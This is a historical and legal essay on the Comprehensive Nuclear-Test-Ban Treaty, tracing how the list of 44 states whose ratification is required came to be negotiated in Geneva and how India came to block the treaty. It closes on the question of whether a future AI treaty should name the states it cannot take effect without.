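# India's blocking of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and whether AI treaties should name the states they cannot start without

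## What the test ban forbids and how a treaty becomes binding

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is an agreement to end nuclear explosions of every size. Diplomats negotiated it in Geneva from January 1994 to August 1996. The UN General Assembly adopted it on 10 September 1996, and US President Bill Clinton was the first to sign it, two weeks later. Thirty years on, 188 states have signed it and 179 have ratified it, meaning they have formally consented to be bound by it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The treaty still lacks full legal force because all 44 states on a specified list must ratify it first, and nine of them, including India, have not.

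Japan and Brazil, for example, have both ratified the treaty, but neither yet owes the other everything it requires. Neither can request the short-notice inspections that would help settle a suspicion of cheating, a gap that Daryl Kimball stresses in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). Most governments keep to the ban anyway, and only North Korea has openly exploded a nuclear device this century. But the others refrain by choice, or under duties much weaker than the treaty's.

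### What counts as a nuclear explosion

Under Article I, the core of the treaty, a state that joins promises not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" (Centre for International Law, *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, 1996). It must also prevent anyone else from setting one off in places under its control, and it may not cause, encourage or help with an explosion elsewhere. For example, a state need not prevent an explosion on the high seas, which it cannot police, but it would break the treaty by paying for one there.

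The article does not list the environments in which explosions are banned. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 had banned them in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and testing continued underground. *Article I*, a US State Department commentary available from the Federation of American Scientists, explains that the 1996 drafters named no environments so that nobody could look for a gap between them.

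The phrase "any other nuclear explosion" also covers explosions for civil engineering, which some governments had hoped to carry out. A bomb's makers can learn much the same things from using it to move earth as from exploding it on a test range. China held out for these "peaceful" explosions through much of the talks before it gave way. The final text lets the first review conference consider permitting them if any party asks, but the conference would have to agree by consensus, so a single government could block permission.

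The treaty does not define an explosion. US negotiators decided at the outset that a technical definition was unnecessary and would probably cause trouble. The limit comes from what governments told one another during the talks. *Unfinished Business* (Johnson 2009), a history of the negotiations by an observer who reported on them from Geneva, recounts that France and the United Kingdom withdrew a proposal for safety tests in 1995. On 11 August of that year, Clinton announced US support for a "zero yield" ban, where yield is the energy an explosion releases. The Arms Control Association bases its account of the treaty's scope on the zero-yield proposal and the negotiating record.

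Under the zero-yield standard, an experiment may release some nuclear energy as long as its chain reaction does not sustain itself. Let *k* be the average number of further atoms that each splitting atom causes to split. When *k* is below 1, the reaction dies away. At *k* = 0.9, its rate falls to about half a percent of the original after fifty generations. When *k* is above 1, the reaction grows, and at *k* = 2 fifty generations multiply its rate about a thousand trillion times. An experiment that stays below 1 is called subcritical and is lawful. The Congressional Research Service (2024) reports that the State Department reads the treaty as banning every test in which the reaction becomes supercritical, with *k* above 1. According to the Arms Control Association, all five recognised nuclear powers understand the ban in roughly this way.

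This line is clear in physics but hard to monitor. A very small explosion may escape detection, or its seismic signal may resemble that of a chemical blast or a minor earthquake. In early 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a very low-yield test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. The available monitoring data neither confirm nor rule out such a test.

Much weapons work remains lawful under the treaty. The Federation of American Scientists' copy of the State Department commentary lists permitted activities, including computer modelling, work with pulsed reactors, subcritical experiments on fissile material, and fusion experiments in which lasers heat millimetre-sized pellets. Governments may still design, build and refurbish warheads. They may also prepare a test site, because negotiators rejected a ban on preparations as unnecessary, too hard to define and too costly to verify.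 The United States reads the treaty as not applying to the use of nuclear weapons in war.

These permissions are probably worth most to states with long test records. The United States carried out more than half of the world's 2,000-odd nuclear explosions. Its programme for maintaining warheads without testing, which included subcritical tests in Nevada and a laser fusion facility in California, cost $4 billion according to the Acronym Institute. India had carried out only one nuclear explosion when the talks opened.

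### From an agreed text to a binding treaty

A government can agree to a treaty's text long before the treaty binds it. The general rules are in the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, whose official English text the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office published in 1980.

Negotiation ends with adoption, the decision that fixes the wording. Under Article 9 of the Convention, every state that took part in the drafting must agree to the text. At an international conference, two-thirds of the states present and voting are enough, unless they choose another rule. The General Assembly has also adopted many texts by resolution, according to the United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), a handbook for drafters. It adopted the test ban this way by 158 votes to 3, as Clinton reported in the message that opens the U.S. Senate's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty*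 (1997). A government that votes for a text accepts the wording as settled but has not yet agreed to obey it.

The next step is signature, which is enough to bind a state to some treaties, but the test ban also requires ratification. For treaties that require ratification, signature shows that a government is willing to continue the process but does not establish its consent to be bound, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. Still, under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, such as a nuclear test, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. India never signed, so it never took on this duty.

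Ratification is a state's formal consent to be bound by a treaty. Governments usually seek approval at home first. In the United States, a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which rejected the test ban in 1999. The government then deposits a document with the treaty's depositary, the official who keeps its records, who in this case is the UN Secretary-General. Article 18 of the Vienna Convention also applies to states that have ratified, but only if entry into force is not "unduly delayed". The Convention doesn't define how long a delay is undue, but the test ban's thirty years may qualify.

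The main obligations begin only when the treaty enters into force. Under the Convention, a state that has consented to a treaty is a "contracting State" whether or not the treaty is in force, and a "party" if the treaty is in force for it. By these definitions, the test ban has 179 contracting states and no parties.

Article 24 of the Vienna Convention governs when a treaty enters into force, and it lets drafters set almost any condition. The Convention had a number clause, which brings a treaty into force once a set number of states have ratified, whichever they are. It required 35 ratifications and did not enter into force until January 1980. The terms of reference of the International Copper Study Group, reproduced in the United Nations handbook, required acceptance by states that together accounted for at least 80 percent of trade in copper. The test ban has a named-state clause, which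 requires the listed states to ratify and does not allow others to take their place.

Drafters may also leave out any condition for entry into force. Unless the negotiating states agree on one in some other way, the treaty then enters into force only when all of them have consented. If ten states draft and adopt such a treaty and nine ratify it within a year, it is still not in force, and the tenth can delay it indefinitely without breaking any rule. Omitting the condition is therefore about the strictest choice available. The test ban's clause is looser in one respect, because it doesn't list most of the world's states, but it works exactly like the default for the 44 it does list.

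Under the last paragraph of Article 24, a treaty's rules on ratification and entry into force apply from the day it is adopted, because they are needed before the treaty is in force. The condition that holds up the test ban has therefore had legal effect since 10 September 1996, although the ban itself has not.

### The Geneva conference and the nuclear states

The Conference on Disarmament, a standing negotiating body in Geneva, drafted the treaty. It had 38 members when the talks began and 61 from June 1996. It decides only by consensus, so any member can block a text. This protects nuclear-armed states, and every other member, from having a majority write their obligations for them. The Conference normally adopted the disarmament treaties it negotiated, according to *30 years later* (2026) by IPPNW, an international medical movement against nuclear weapons. But India blocked consensus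 in August 1996, and the treaty's supporters took the text to the General Assembly, where a majority could adopt it.

The consensus rule and the list of 44 each let one state hold up all the rest, but at different stages. Consensus in Geneva governed the treaty's adoption, and the General Assembly offered a way around it. The list governs entry into force, and no vote in another body can replace a missing ratification.

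Most of the states that accepted the ban gave up little, because the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, already barred them from developing nuclear devices and therefore from testing any. That treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a device before 1 January 1967, which are the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. It left these five free to test underground. India, Pakistan and Israel did not join the treaty and had nuclear capabilities by the 1990s. No treaty barred them from testing underground either.

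According to Johnson, the Geneva talks were mainly meant to cap weapons development by the five recognised nuclear-weapon states and to further constrain India, Israel and Pakistan. Governments gave little serious thought to negotiating among those eight alone, because they wanted the greater authority of a treaty in which the whole world had a share. As a result, the number of ratifications makes the treaty look more successful than it is. In 1996 the ban was a substantially new restraint for only those eight governments, and only France and the United Kingdom now appear among the ratifying states listed by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

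### India's position before the talks

On 1 March 1954 a US hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll, in the Pacific, produced a much larger blast than its designers had expected. Fallout contaminated nearby islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, at least one of whom died. On 2 April Jawaharlal Nehru, the prime minister of India, called for a "standstill agreement" on nuclear testing, and in July his proposal went to the UN Disarmament Commission. Goldblat (1997), in *The CTBT*, traces all later test-ban negotiations back to this proposal. A complete ban became a regular demand of the Non-Aligned Movement, the group of developing states in which Nehru was a leading figure.

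India joined the partial ban of 1963 but refused the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It called that treaty discriminatory because it restricted states without nuclear weapons and did little to curb the arsenals of states that had them. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device beneath the Rajasthan desert and described the explosion as peaceful. The explosion broke neither treaty, because the partial ban did not cover contained underground explosions and India had never accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It proved that India could build a nuclear device, but it came seven years too late to make India a recognised nuclear-weapon state. By then India had been publicly committed to a test ban for twenty years.

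Those things were compatible as long as a test ban looked like a step towards disarmament by everyone. That became harder to believe in May 1995, when the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which had an initial term of 25 years, extended it indefinitely. They also adopted a programme that put a comprehensive test ban at the top of the agenda, which added to the pressure to finish the Geneva talks by the end of 1996. For India, the extension made permanent the division between the five states with recognised arsenals and everyone else. India had carried out only one nuclear explosion, and a test ban on that timetable would have fixed its place in the second group.

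Drafters of a treaty on artificial intelligence would also have to decide which states must ratify it before it takes effect. If the treaty didn't specify this, Article 24 would by default require every negotiating state to ratify. If it required only a set number of ratifications, it could take effect without the states whose companies build the most capable systems. Naming those states would prevent that, but would also let each of them block the treaty, as India has been able to block the test ban since 1996.

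## Choosing whose ratification to require: how the list of 44 states was made

The negotiators in Geneva knew which eight governments the ban was meant to restrain. They disagreed about whether all eight had to ratify it before it took effect, and about how to write such a condition without giving India, Israel and Pakistan a legal status alongside the five nuclear-weapon states. The second dispute is why the list has 44 states instead of eight.

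Both disputes became acute late in the negotiations. Many delegations assumed that the clause on entry into force would be settled in the final weeks, as it had been in the talks on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Johnson writes that delegations did little more than identify the options in the first thirty months of discussion.

### The formulas of 1994 to 1996

The table lists the main proposals in Johnson's account. Several refer to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which keeps records of the world's reactors. The two American entries are less certain than the rest because Johnson learned of them in conversation with diplomats and never obtained a paper setting them out.

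| Proposer | Rule | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden, December 1993 | 40 ratifications, including the five nuclear-weapon states | Secure the five and keep the rest flexible |
| Japan | Any 30 ratifications | Start early, then press the others to join |
| Australia and Indonesia | Any 60 ratifications | Stop one state's politics from holding up the treaty |
| Russia, February 1994 | 65 ratifications, including every state with nuclear reactors or a nuclear research programme | Cover all eight without naming them |
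| Britain and France, early 1994 | Every member of the Conference on Disarmament | Cover all eight, once the Conference had admitted Israel |
| China, June 1994 | Every Conference member and every state with reactors known to the IAEA | Cover all eight as strictly as possible |
| United States, first version | 95 percent of the states on a list | Keep a long list but deny each state a veto |
| United States, second version | The five, with a conference after two years that could waive the other conditions | Secure the five and get round other holdouts |
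| Austria, June 1995 | Provisional application, if ratifying states agree to it after two years | Start the monitoring before entry into force |
| Iran, February 1996 | 65 of the 68 states on the IAEA's list | Deny each state a veto |
| Australia, February 1996 | About 75 Conference members and observers, with a waiver conference after two years | Keep a long list but allow a way round it |
| Britain, March 1996 | Every state on the IAEA's list with no treaty duty to forgo nuclear weapons | Cover the eight and nobody else |

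Most of the world had already renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under the plain number clauses, 60 of those states could have brought the ban into force without any government that was free to test. Sir Michael Weston, the British ambassador, made this objection in January 1994. Supporters of a number accepted the risk because they thought a treaty in force would put more pressure on the remaining states than one that could not take effect until they ratified it.

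From the start, Russia, Britain, France and China wanted to require ratification by all eight states, and each looked for a neutral criterion that would include them. Russia's criterion was having reactors. Britain's was membership of the Conference, and Weston argued that a body working by consensus could reasonably expect everyone who had agreed to a text to ratify it. His argument depended on the consensus holding and on the Conference soon admitting Israel, but the United States was blocking the planned enlargement because it would also admit Iraq. By the end of 1994, Britain and France had given up on membership as the criterion and moved towards Russia's list of reactor states.

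The American percentage and the Iranian count are nearly the same rule. Ninety-five percent of the 68 states on the IAEA's list is 64.6, so a treaty that needed that percentage would need 65 states. Either rule counts India the same as Bangladesh and lets any three states stay out. Critics of the Iranian draft pointed out that the missing three could all come from the eight that mattered.

A waiver conference was more promising. Under the American version, if the treaty was not in force two years after opening for signature, the states that had ratified could meet and waive the unmet conditions, provided that all five nuclear-weapon states were among them. Many delegations liked the idea, but few liked the requirement that all five ratify first. Mexico called it "multi-hostage taking", because each of the five would keep a veto while every other state lost its own. China, by contrast, objected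 that singling out the five discriminated against them. Australia's draft of February 1996 kept the conference but dropped the requirement.

Austria proposed keeping the conditions for entry into force but allowing states that had ratified to agree to apply all or part of the treaty provisionally until those conditions were met. These states would run and pay for the monitoring among themselves. The United States objected most strongly, arguing that without full legal force, nobody could insist on inspecting a suspected violator that refused. Other delegations, with Pakistan and some Middle Eastern states in mind, asked whether a majority's decision would bind a state that had ratified but voted against provisional application.

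### A formula for eight states

On 4 March 1996 the British delegation stopped looking for a neutral test and, according to Johnson, circulated an informal paper proposing to require ratification by every state on the IAEA's list that had not promised in a binding treaty to forgo nuclear weapons.

The formula starts with the IAEA's list of 68 states and removes the non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which are nearly all of them. Brazil had not joined the treaty but drops out too, because it belonged to the Latin American nuclear-weapon-free zone. That leaves India, Israel, Pakistan and the five nuclear-weapon states the treaty recognises.

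This formula described exactly who had to stop testing, but almost everyone disliked it. Japan and South Africa feared that a new legal category of eight would blur the line between nuclear and non-nuclear states. Egypt and other Arab governments would not accept anything that seemed to recognise an Israeli arsenal. Some of the five did not want to share their status, even though they insisted that the treaty bind the other three. China and India called the formula discriminatory. Pakistan unexpectedly took it up and had it put into the working text.

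Israel's position shows most clearly why the list had to be long. Israel neither confirmed nor denied having nuclear weapons, and a list of only eight states would have made that ambiguity hard to maintain. It was willing to appear on a list of more than forty states with nuclear technology, where its inclusion implied nothing about weapons.

### Ramaker's two drafts

Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch ambassador, chaired the test-ban committee in 1996. The General Assembly wanted a treaty ready for signature by September, but a meeting on 23 May produced no leading formula for its entry into force. On 28 May Ramaker presented a complete draft that included a rule no delegation had formally proposed. Under this rule, the treaty would enter into force once 37 particular states had ratified it. These were the states hosting either a primary seismic station, which records shocks in the ground, or a radionuclide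 laboratory, which analyses radioactive particles. Both kinds of facility were part of the International Monitoring System, the network that would detect explosions.

The reasoning was that a government willing to host part of the system had already shown some commitment to the treaty. Accounts differ on whether Canada or Britain thought of it first. Ramaker later told Johnson that he had meant the rule as a placeholder and had chosen it partly because nobody had a stake in it. He was also under pressure from China and Russia, which, according to senior Dutch officials, had said they would not work from any chair's draft that did not require all eight to ratify. But at the time he told the Conference that the formula seemed "to indicate the way forward", which suggests he may have meant it as more than a placeholder.

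The rule had practical and political defects. Station sites were supposed to change as the network developed, and two more countries added stations soon after the draft appeared. Mexico objected that the rule would give a veto to small states that had taken no part in the talks. Scientists who had spent years designing the network did not want the location of its stations to determine which states held a veto. A state could also protest by taking its stations out of the system, as India did on 26 June.

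By then the placeholder clause was difficult to remove or loosen because three governments liked it. Grigory Berdennikov, the Russian ambassador, declared that Russia was satisfied with it and regarded it as final, and China and Pakistan quickly endorsed it.

Ramaker tried on 20 June. His new paper kept the 37 states as the first condition but added a fallback with several stages:

1. If the 37 had not all ratified within five years of the opening for signature, a second test would apply.
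2. If at least 75 states had ratified by then, the treaty would enter into force automatically 180 days later.
3. Any ratifying state could interrupt this by requesting a conference, which could still bring the treaty into force by a two-thirds majority.
4. A ratifying state that disagreed with the decision could put off its own membership until the original condition was met or it changed its mind.

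For a treaty opened in September 1996, the fallback could have taken effect in late March 2002 at the earliest. Unlike the earlier waivers, which required ratifying states to act to start the treaty, the fallback in Ramaker's paper would start it unless somebody acted to stop it. One objector could force a vote but could not win it alone. The fourth stage addressed the concerns of Egypt and Pakistan, neither of which wanted to be bound while its rival was not.

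China, Russia, Pakistan and Britain rejected the paper. India, the United States, Israel and Japan showed interest but did not fight for it. ACRONYM's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), which Johnson wrote the year after the talks, says the paper came too late. It was also complicated and still rested on the discredited list of stations. Johnson thinks a similar scheme might have succeeded if it had been in the draft of 28 May, when governments were looking for a text to work from. That seems plausible, since the states that wanted a strict clause gained much of their advantage from already having one in print.

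On 26 June Antonio de Icaza, the Mexican ambassador guiding the discussions on this clause, asked each delegation whether it could accept the version of 28 May. Most apparently thought he was asking whether they had instructions to oppose it. Only India said no, although several others said they would have preferred something more flexible. The clause survived, even though most delegations disliked it, because few governments had told their ambassadors to oppose it.

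### From two reactor lists to Annex 2

On 28 June Ramaker dropped the monitoring stations and returned to two older ideas, Conference membership and the IAEA's records. A state is on the new list, Annex 2, if it meets both of these conditions:

- It was a member of the Conference on Disarmament on 18 June 1996 and formally took part in that year's session.
- It appears in the IAEA's table of power reactors published in April 1996, or in its table of research reactors published in December 1995.

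Annex 2 lists the participating members that had power reactors or research reactors. Kenya and Mongolia were members but had no reactors, so they are not on the list. The Czech Republic had power reactors but was not a member, so it is not on the list either, although neighbouring Slovakia is. Bangladesh qualified with a research reactor, and complained that for one of the world's poorest countries ratification would come down to "budgetary arithmetic".

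The cut-off date mattered because the Conference had enlarged on 17 June, and a list drawn up a few days earlier would have missed Israel. The wording on formal participation excluded two states that would otherwise have been candidates. Yugoslavia was still a member in name, but the Conference had barred it from taking part during the wars that broke up the country. Iraq had just joined in the enlargement. The United States did not want Saddam Hussein to be able to hold up the treaty by refusing to ratify, and Johnson reports that the wording left Iraq out to meet that concern.

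The drafters did not apply this caution to the other new members. As a condition of entry, all 23 had promised that for two years none of them would block the Conference's decisions alone. Annex 2 then gave each of those with a reactor, including North Korea, a permanent veto over the treaty's entry into force.

*The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, a fifth-anniversary statement by the treaty's organisation in Vienna (CTBTO), describes the list much as the annex does, saying that the 44 states took part in the 1996 session and appear in the IAEA's records. That is correct, but it does not explain why anyone wanted those criteria. The aim was to require ratification by eight of the 44. The other 36 had already accepted a duty not to acquire nuclear weapons, and they were included so that the eight would not be singled out.

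The other 36 names made the condition much harder to meet. If each state had a 98 percent chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance that all eight would ratify would be 0.98⁸, or about 85 percent, and the chance that all 44 would ratify would be 0.98⁴⁴, or about 41 percent. Real decisions are not independent, least of all those of India and Pakistan, so these figures are only illustrative. But every extra name adds another parliament, budget and set of regional quarrels, and these 36 added no new restraint on testing.

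### What Article XIV requires

The clause that refers to this list has five paragraphs, here in the Centre for International Law's copy of the treaty.

Under paragraph 1, the treaty enters into force 180 days after all 44 states in Annex 2 have deposited their ratifications, "but in no case earlier than two years after its opening for signature". The ban therefore could not have begun before 24 September 1998. No set number of ratifications can replace those of the listed states, and the condition has no expiry date. The list is also fixed, so it does not change when a state shuts its last reactor or builds its first.

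Under paragraph 2, if the treaty is not in force after three years, a majority of the states that have ratified may ask the UN Secretary-General to convene a conference. The conference examines how far the condition has been met and decides "by consensus" what measures, consistent with international law, might speed up ratification. Canada had proposed this kind of "political conference", and Ramaker revived the idea in the last days. Unlike the waiver conference that the United States and Australia had proposed, it cannot waive the condition. It can only encourage ratification, and any ratifying state can prevent it from agreeing on how to do so.

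India objected that "measures" might mean sanctions. According to the Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on a Nuclear Test Ban* (1996), Ramaker replied on 9 August that the paragraph did not refer to the Security Council's enforcement powers. He added that Article XIV placed no legal obligation on a state outside the treaty, even if entry into force depended on that state. India was not reassured, and according to UNODA's *History of the Treaty* it considered the clause unprecedented in multilateral practice.

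Paragraph 3 repeats the conference on later anniversaries until the treaty enters into force, unless the participants decide otherwise. Paragraph 4 invites every state that has signed to attend as an observer, so signatories that are holding up the treaty can be present while others discuss how to persuade them. Under paragraph 5, once the treaty is in force, it binds each new state thirty days after that state deposits its ratification or accession.

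Two other articles make the clause hard to escape. Article XV forbids reservations to the treaty's articles and annexes, so a state cannot exempt itself from Article XIV when it ratifies. Article VII allows amendments only after entry into force, so the parties cannot shorten the list until every state on it has ratified and the change would no longer help.

Mexico told the committee that this was the treaty's "most serious shortcoming", because states that wanted to apply the ban among themselves had no way to do so. Nigeria still preferred to require a number of ratifications rather than those of named states. Algeria accepted the clause but stated for the record that it set no precedent for future treaties. Forty delegations, including all five nuclear-weapon states, said they supported the text although none of them was fully satisfied with it.

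### What each government wanted

Pakistan gave the clearest defence of the strict clause. In its statement in the Conference on Disarmament's report, it called the ban an "all or nothing" treaty. It argued that if one capable state kept the right to test, others would keep it too, because their security interests were "interlocking". Pakistan would not give up testing while India remained free to test, and a clause that required both states to ratify would keep the ban from taking effect until both had accepted it. This argument is serious, but it was also convenient for Pakistan, which could support the treaty in public, confident that it would not be bound until India joined. Pakistan said in the same statement that signing and ratifying could not commit a state to the basic obligations before entry into force.

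Egypt was concerned about Israel, which had stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty while Egypt and most other Arab states had joined. Egypt wanted a condition that required Israel's ratification but did not describe Israel as a nuclear power. A long list of states with reactors achieved both aims.

Britain was the most vocal advocate of the strict clause, and its reasons were the hardest for other delegations to understand. Its official reason was that the treaty was meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, so it had to include every nuclear-capable state that no other agreement barred from testing. Weston also expected a strict clause to reassure Pakistan enough that it would sign, and thought India would then find it intolerable to be the only such state left outside. He later told Johnson that Pakistan had specifically promised Britain that it would join if the treaty required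 India's ratification. On 10 September 1996, however, Pakistan voted for the treaty but announced that it would not sign until its regional situation allowed.

Some diplomats suspected Britain of holding a grudge. The American testing moratorium of 1992 had closed the Nevada site to Britain, whose weapons establishment had planned at least three more explosions there for its Trident warhead. One German diplomat called Article XIV "Britain's Revenge". This was gossip, though Weston confirmed to Johnson that the Ministry of Defence, more than the Foreign Office, was behind the refusal to compromise.

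China wanted to be treated as an equal among the five recognized nuclear-weapon states and did not want India to become a serious nuclear competitor. Some negotiators suspected that it also wanted more time to test. Sha Zukang, the Chinese ambassador, had said in September 1995 that China would stop testing once the treaty entered into force, and a strict entry-into-force clause could have delayed that for years. The suspicion faded when China carried out its last test on 29 July 1996 and announced a moratorium from the next day.

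The United States would have preferred a looser clause, one that required ratification by the five but was flexible about everyone else. But its delegation cared most about on-site inspections, and it tried to use its position on entry into force to get better inspection terms from China and Russia. When that failed, it publicly opposed the list of 37. On 28 June a group of prominent former officials and scientists got the White House to promise that Clinton would seek something more flexible. That same day, Ramaker declared the negotiations over. In early July the administration decided to back his text as it stood, because reopening one article might have undone agreement on the rest.

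Russia's motives puzzled Johnson, since an Indian test was hardly a threat to Russia. She suggests that Russia wanted to be sure of China, which might not join without India, and that it saw the treaty mainly as a way to put legal limits on the three states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. She also links Russia's harder line on entry into force partly to an episode in August 1995, when Clinton angered Russian diplomats by announcing his support for a zero-yield ban after giving Russia less than a day's notice.

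Berdennikov gave a different explanation on 10 September 2026, the thirtieth anniversary of the treaty's adoption, at a discussion held by the Valdai Club, a Russian foreign-policy forum. *Посол России раскрыл причину невступления в силу договора о запрете ядерных испытаний* ("Russian ambassador reveals why the nuclear test ban treaty is not in force", 2026), published by the Russian news site Lenta.ru, reports his remarks. He said that Russia had insisted on a definite list of 44 states, instead of a set number of ratifications, to avoid at all costs a situation in which the treaty bound Russia while the United States and its closest allies somehow escaped. He added that Britain and France had since ratified, but the American attempt had failed.

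The fear was reasonable, and the US Senate's vote in 1999 bore it out, but it explains only part of the list. To guard against the United States escaping the treaty, Russia needed a clause that named the United States, and perhaps Britain and France. Sweden's 1993 formula did that, as did every American proposal that named the five. This motive doesn't explain why the list includes India or Pakistan, let alone Peru. Berdennikov was also speaking thirty years later, to a Russian audience, when blaming Washington was easy. The report also contains errors. It gives about 148 votes for the treaty in the General Assembly, when there were 158, and omits Russia from the states that have not ratified. It is good evidence of how Russia's chief negotiator now explains the clause, but weaker evidence of what Moscow would have refused in June 1996.

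### Would a looser clause have driven anyone away?

Johnson argues in her history that the strict clause was unnecessary. She writes that China, Russia and Britain forced it through, but that none of the three would have rejected the treaty over something "a little less rigid". She thinks Pakistan and the Arab states probably would not have blocked it either. If she is right, the treaty has been delayed for thirty years by a demand that China, Russia and Britain would have dropped if other states had resisted it.

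Her own earlier reports are more cautious. In Disarmament Diplomacy's *Issue No. 7, July* (1996), written as the talks were ending, she described Russia, Britain and China as determined to have all eight. She reported that those who wanted flexibility thought reopening the text was hopeless unless the United States and France could move the other three. In the 1997 ACRONYM report, she called the demand "seemingly non-negotiable". Her firmer claim of 2009 draws on interviews she carried out between 2000 and 2002. She had campaigned for a test ban at Greenpeace before reporting on the talks, so she had reason to wish the outcome had been avoidable. She may still be right, but the claim needs checking country by country.

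There is good evidence that Britain would not have abandoned the treaty over this clause. At the G7 summit in Lyon on 27–29 June 1996, Clinton raised the matter with John Major, the British prime minister. Weston, Britain's ambassador, then received a telephone call instructing him to be more flexible. Members of the British and French delegations told Johnson about the call at the time, and Weston discussed it with her in 2002.

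China's position is harder to judge. Sha told Johnson in 2000 that binding the three states had been very important, but he never called it "make or break". He did use such language about inspections and peaceful nuclear explosions, and China still made significant concessions on both, which suggests that it would have given way here too. But from 28 May onwards the draft already contained what China wanted on entry into force, so Sha had no occasion to threaten anyone over it. That makes the lack of a threat weaker evidence that China would have compromised.

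For Russia, Johnson relies mostly on a memo she never saw. A former State Department official told her in April 2002 that Moscow had written directly to Washington at the height of the deadlock. Moscow reportedly proposed that if the Conference could not finish by September, the five should conclude a treaty among themselves and then open it to others. If so, Russia could accept a ban that depended only on the five. Washington wanted a treaty negotiated by everyone and did not take up the suggestion.

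This support is thin because it rests on one unnamed source, speaking six years after the event, and the document is reportedly still classified. When Johnson asked Berdennikov about it, he recalled hearing "something" like it but seemed to doubt its authenticity. Ramaker knew nothing about it. Berdennikov had also told her in 2001 that Russia could not have compromised. Johnson reports all of this and says that the full truth is not established. Even a genuine memo would leave some doubt, because a proposal for use if the talks collapsed is not the same as consent to a looser clause while they continued.

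Berdennikov's 2026 statement unexpectedly lends her some support. If Russia's overriding fear was that the United States would escape, a clause naming the five would have largely addressed it, which fits what the memo is said to have proposed. The match is only suggestive, because he was contrasting a list with a number, and Lenta.ru does not report him saying that a shorter list would have been enough.

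Pakistan could have blocked a looser text in Geneva as easily as India blocked the strict one, so Johnson's remark that Pakistan lacked the political weight to impose its preference is incomplete. The treaty's supporters could also have taken the looser text to the General Assembly over Pakistan's objection, as they did with the strict one over India's. Pakistan would probably have stayed outside the treaty, as it has anyway.

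The evidence makes it likely that all five would have signed a treaty that required the five to ratify but had some way to enter into force without the other three. It does not show that they would have accepted Australia's 60 or Japan's 30, under which the ban could have bound some of the five and not others. Ramaker had almost none of this evidence in June 1996. Two governments were telling him that they would not work from a looser draft, a third had not yet changed its instructions, and he had a deadline in September. If he proposed a looser draft anyway and they were not bluffing, there might be no treaty, whereas the strict clause would produce a treaty that all five supported but that could not enter into force without India.

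## Handling a named state that refuses: India's objections, its veto and the route around it

In September 1994 Satish Chandra, then India's ambassador in Geneva, told the Conference on Disarmament that the test ban had to include certain countries "key to the success" of the treaty from the start. He didn't list them, but India was plainly one. Mistry (1998), in *India and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, takes the remark as a sign that India expected to join. Two years later India vetoed the text in Geneva and voted against it in New York. Its strongest complaint was that the treaty required India's ratification.

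India's position hardened after the indefinite extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in May 1995. Indian officials and analysts had not expected the extension to pass so easily, or with the help of friendly governments such as South Africa's. China exploded a nuclear device within days and France announced a new series of tests, which Indian newspapers took as proof of bad faith. According to Mistry, India's old opposition to the Non-Proliferation Treaty then carried over to the test ban.

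The general election of April and May 1996 made compromise harder still. The Congress Party lost power, and on 16 May Atal Bihari Vajpayee became prime minister. His party, the BJP, wanted India to arm openly. Johnson cites later reports that Vajpayee authorised nuclear tests at once. He lost a vote of confidence after twelve days, before anyone could carry them out, and a minority coalition called the United Front took over. Its prime minister, H. D. Deve Gowda, neither approved the tests nor ruled them out.

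Mistry thinks the weakness of these governments explains much of what followed. Strong Indian governments could accept limits on the nuclear programme. Nehru signed the partial ban in 1963, a year after China routed the Indian army, and the Congress government still supported a test ban in 1994 while its opponents called its talks with Washington a disgrace. Mistry argues that India could have signed if the negotiators had finished in 1994 or 1995. That is a guess based on a few episodes, but it fits the mood of the summer of 1996. On 2 August a member told the lower house that America did not want India to be a strong nation, according to the debates published by the Parliament of India (1996).

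Opinion was less uniform than the speeches suggested. In a 1994 poll of the Indian elite that Mistry cites, 33 percent wanted an open nuclear arsenal, while 57 percent supported the existing policy of keeping the ability to build one without doing so. Of those 57 percent, 58 percent, or about a third of everyone polled, would have given up that ability if the nuclear-weapon states had agreed to disarm by a fixed timetable.

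### India's objections to the ban itself

On 29 January 1996 India submitted papers on the treaty's preamble, its review and its entry into force. Arundhati Ghose, who had succeeded Chandra as ambassador, said 1996 was "a testing time for all of us", which the Acronym Institute described as a joke about press rumours that India was preparing a nuclear test. The paper on entry into force proposed that the treaty start only after all its parties had committed themselves to eliminating nuclear weapons "within a well defined time framework (of ten years)". India argued that a ban without such a commitment would freeze everyone's weapons development at its current level, and so make the five nuclear-weapon states' lead permanent.

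The five would not accept a timetable, and India had not previously demanded one as a condition of a test ban. In 1994 its delegates had called disarmament "a complex issue" and asked for guarantees against nuclear attack in the meantime. John Holum, who directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, said in January 1996 that holding one goal hostage to another was "a sure way to fail at both". On 30 August, Prakash Shah, India's ambassador in New York, told reporters that India had only wanted a commitment in the preamble and had not specified a date, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference by Permanent Representative of India* (1996). His account is hard to reconcile with the ten years given in the January paper.

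Many delegations suspected that India's proposals were not serious. Johnson writes that even the other non-aligned states became sceptical when India would not help them put disarmament language into the preamble. But the nuclear powers gave India little reason to try. The three Western nuclear powers accepted some compromise wording but refused to strengthen the preamble further unless India promised to sign.

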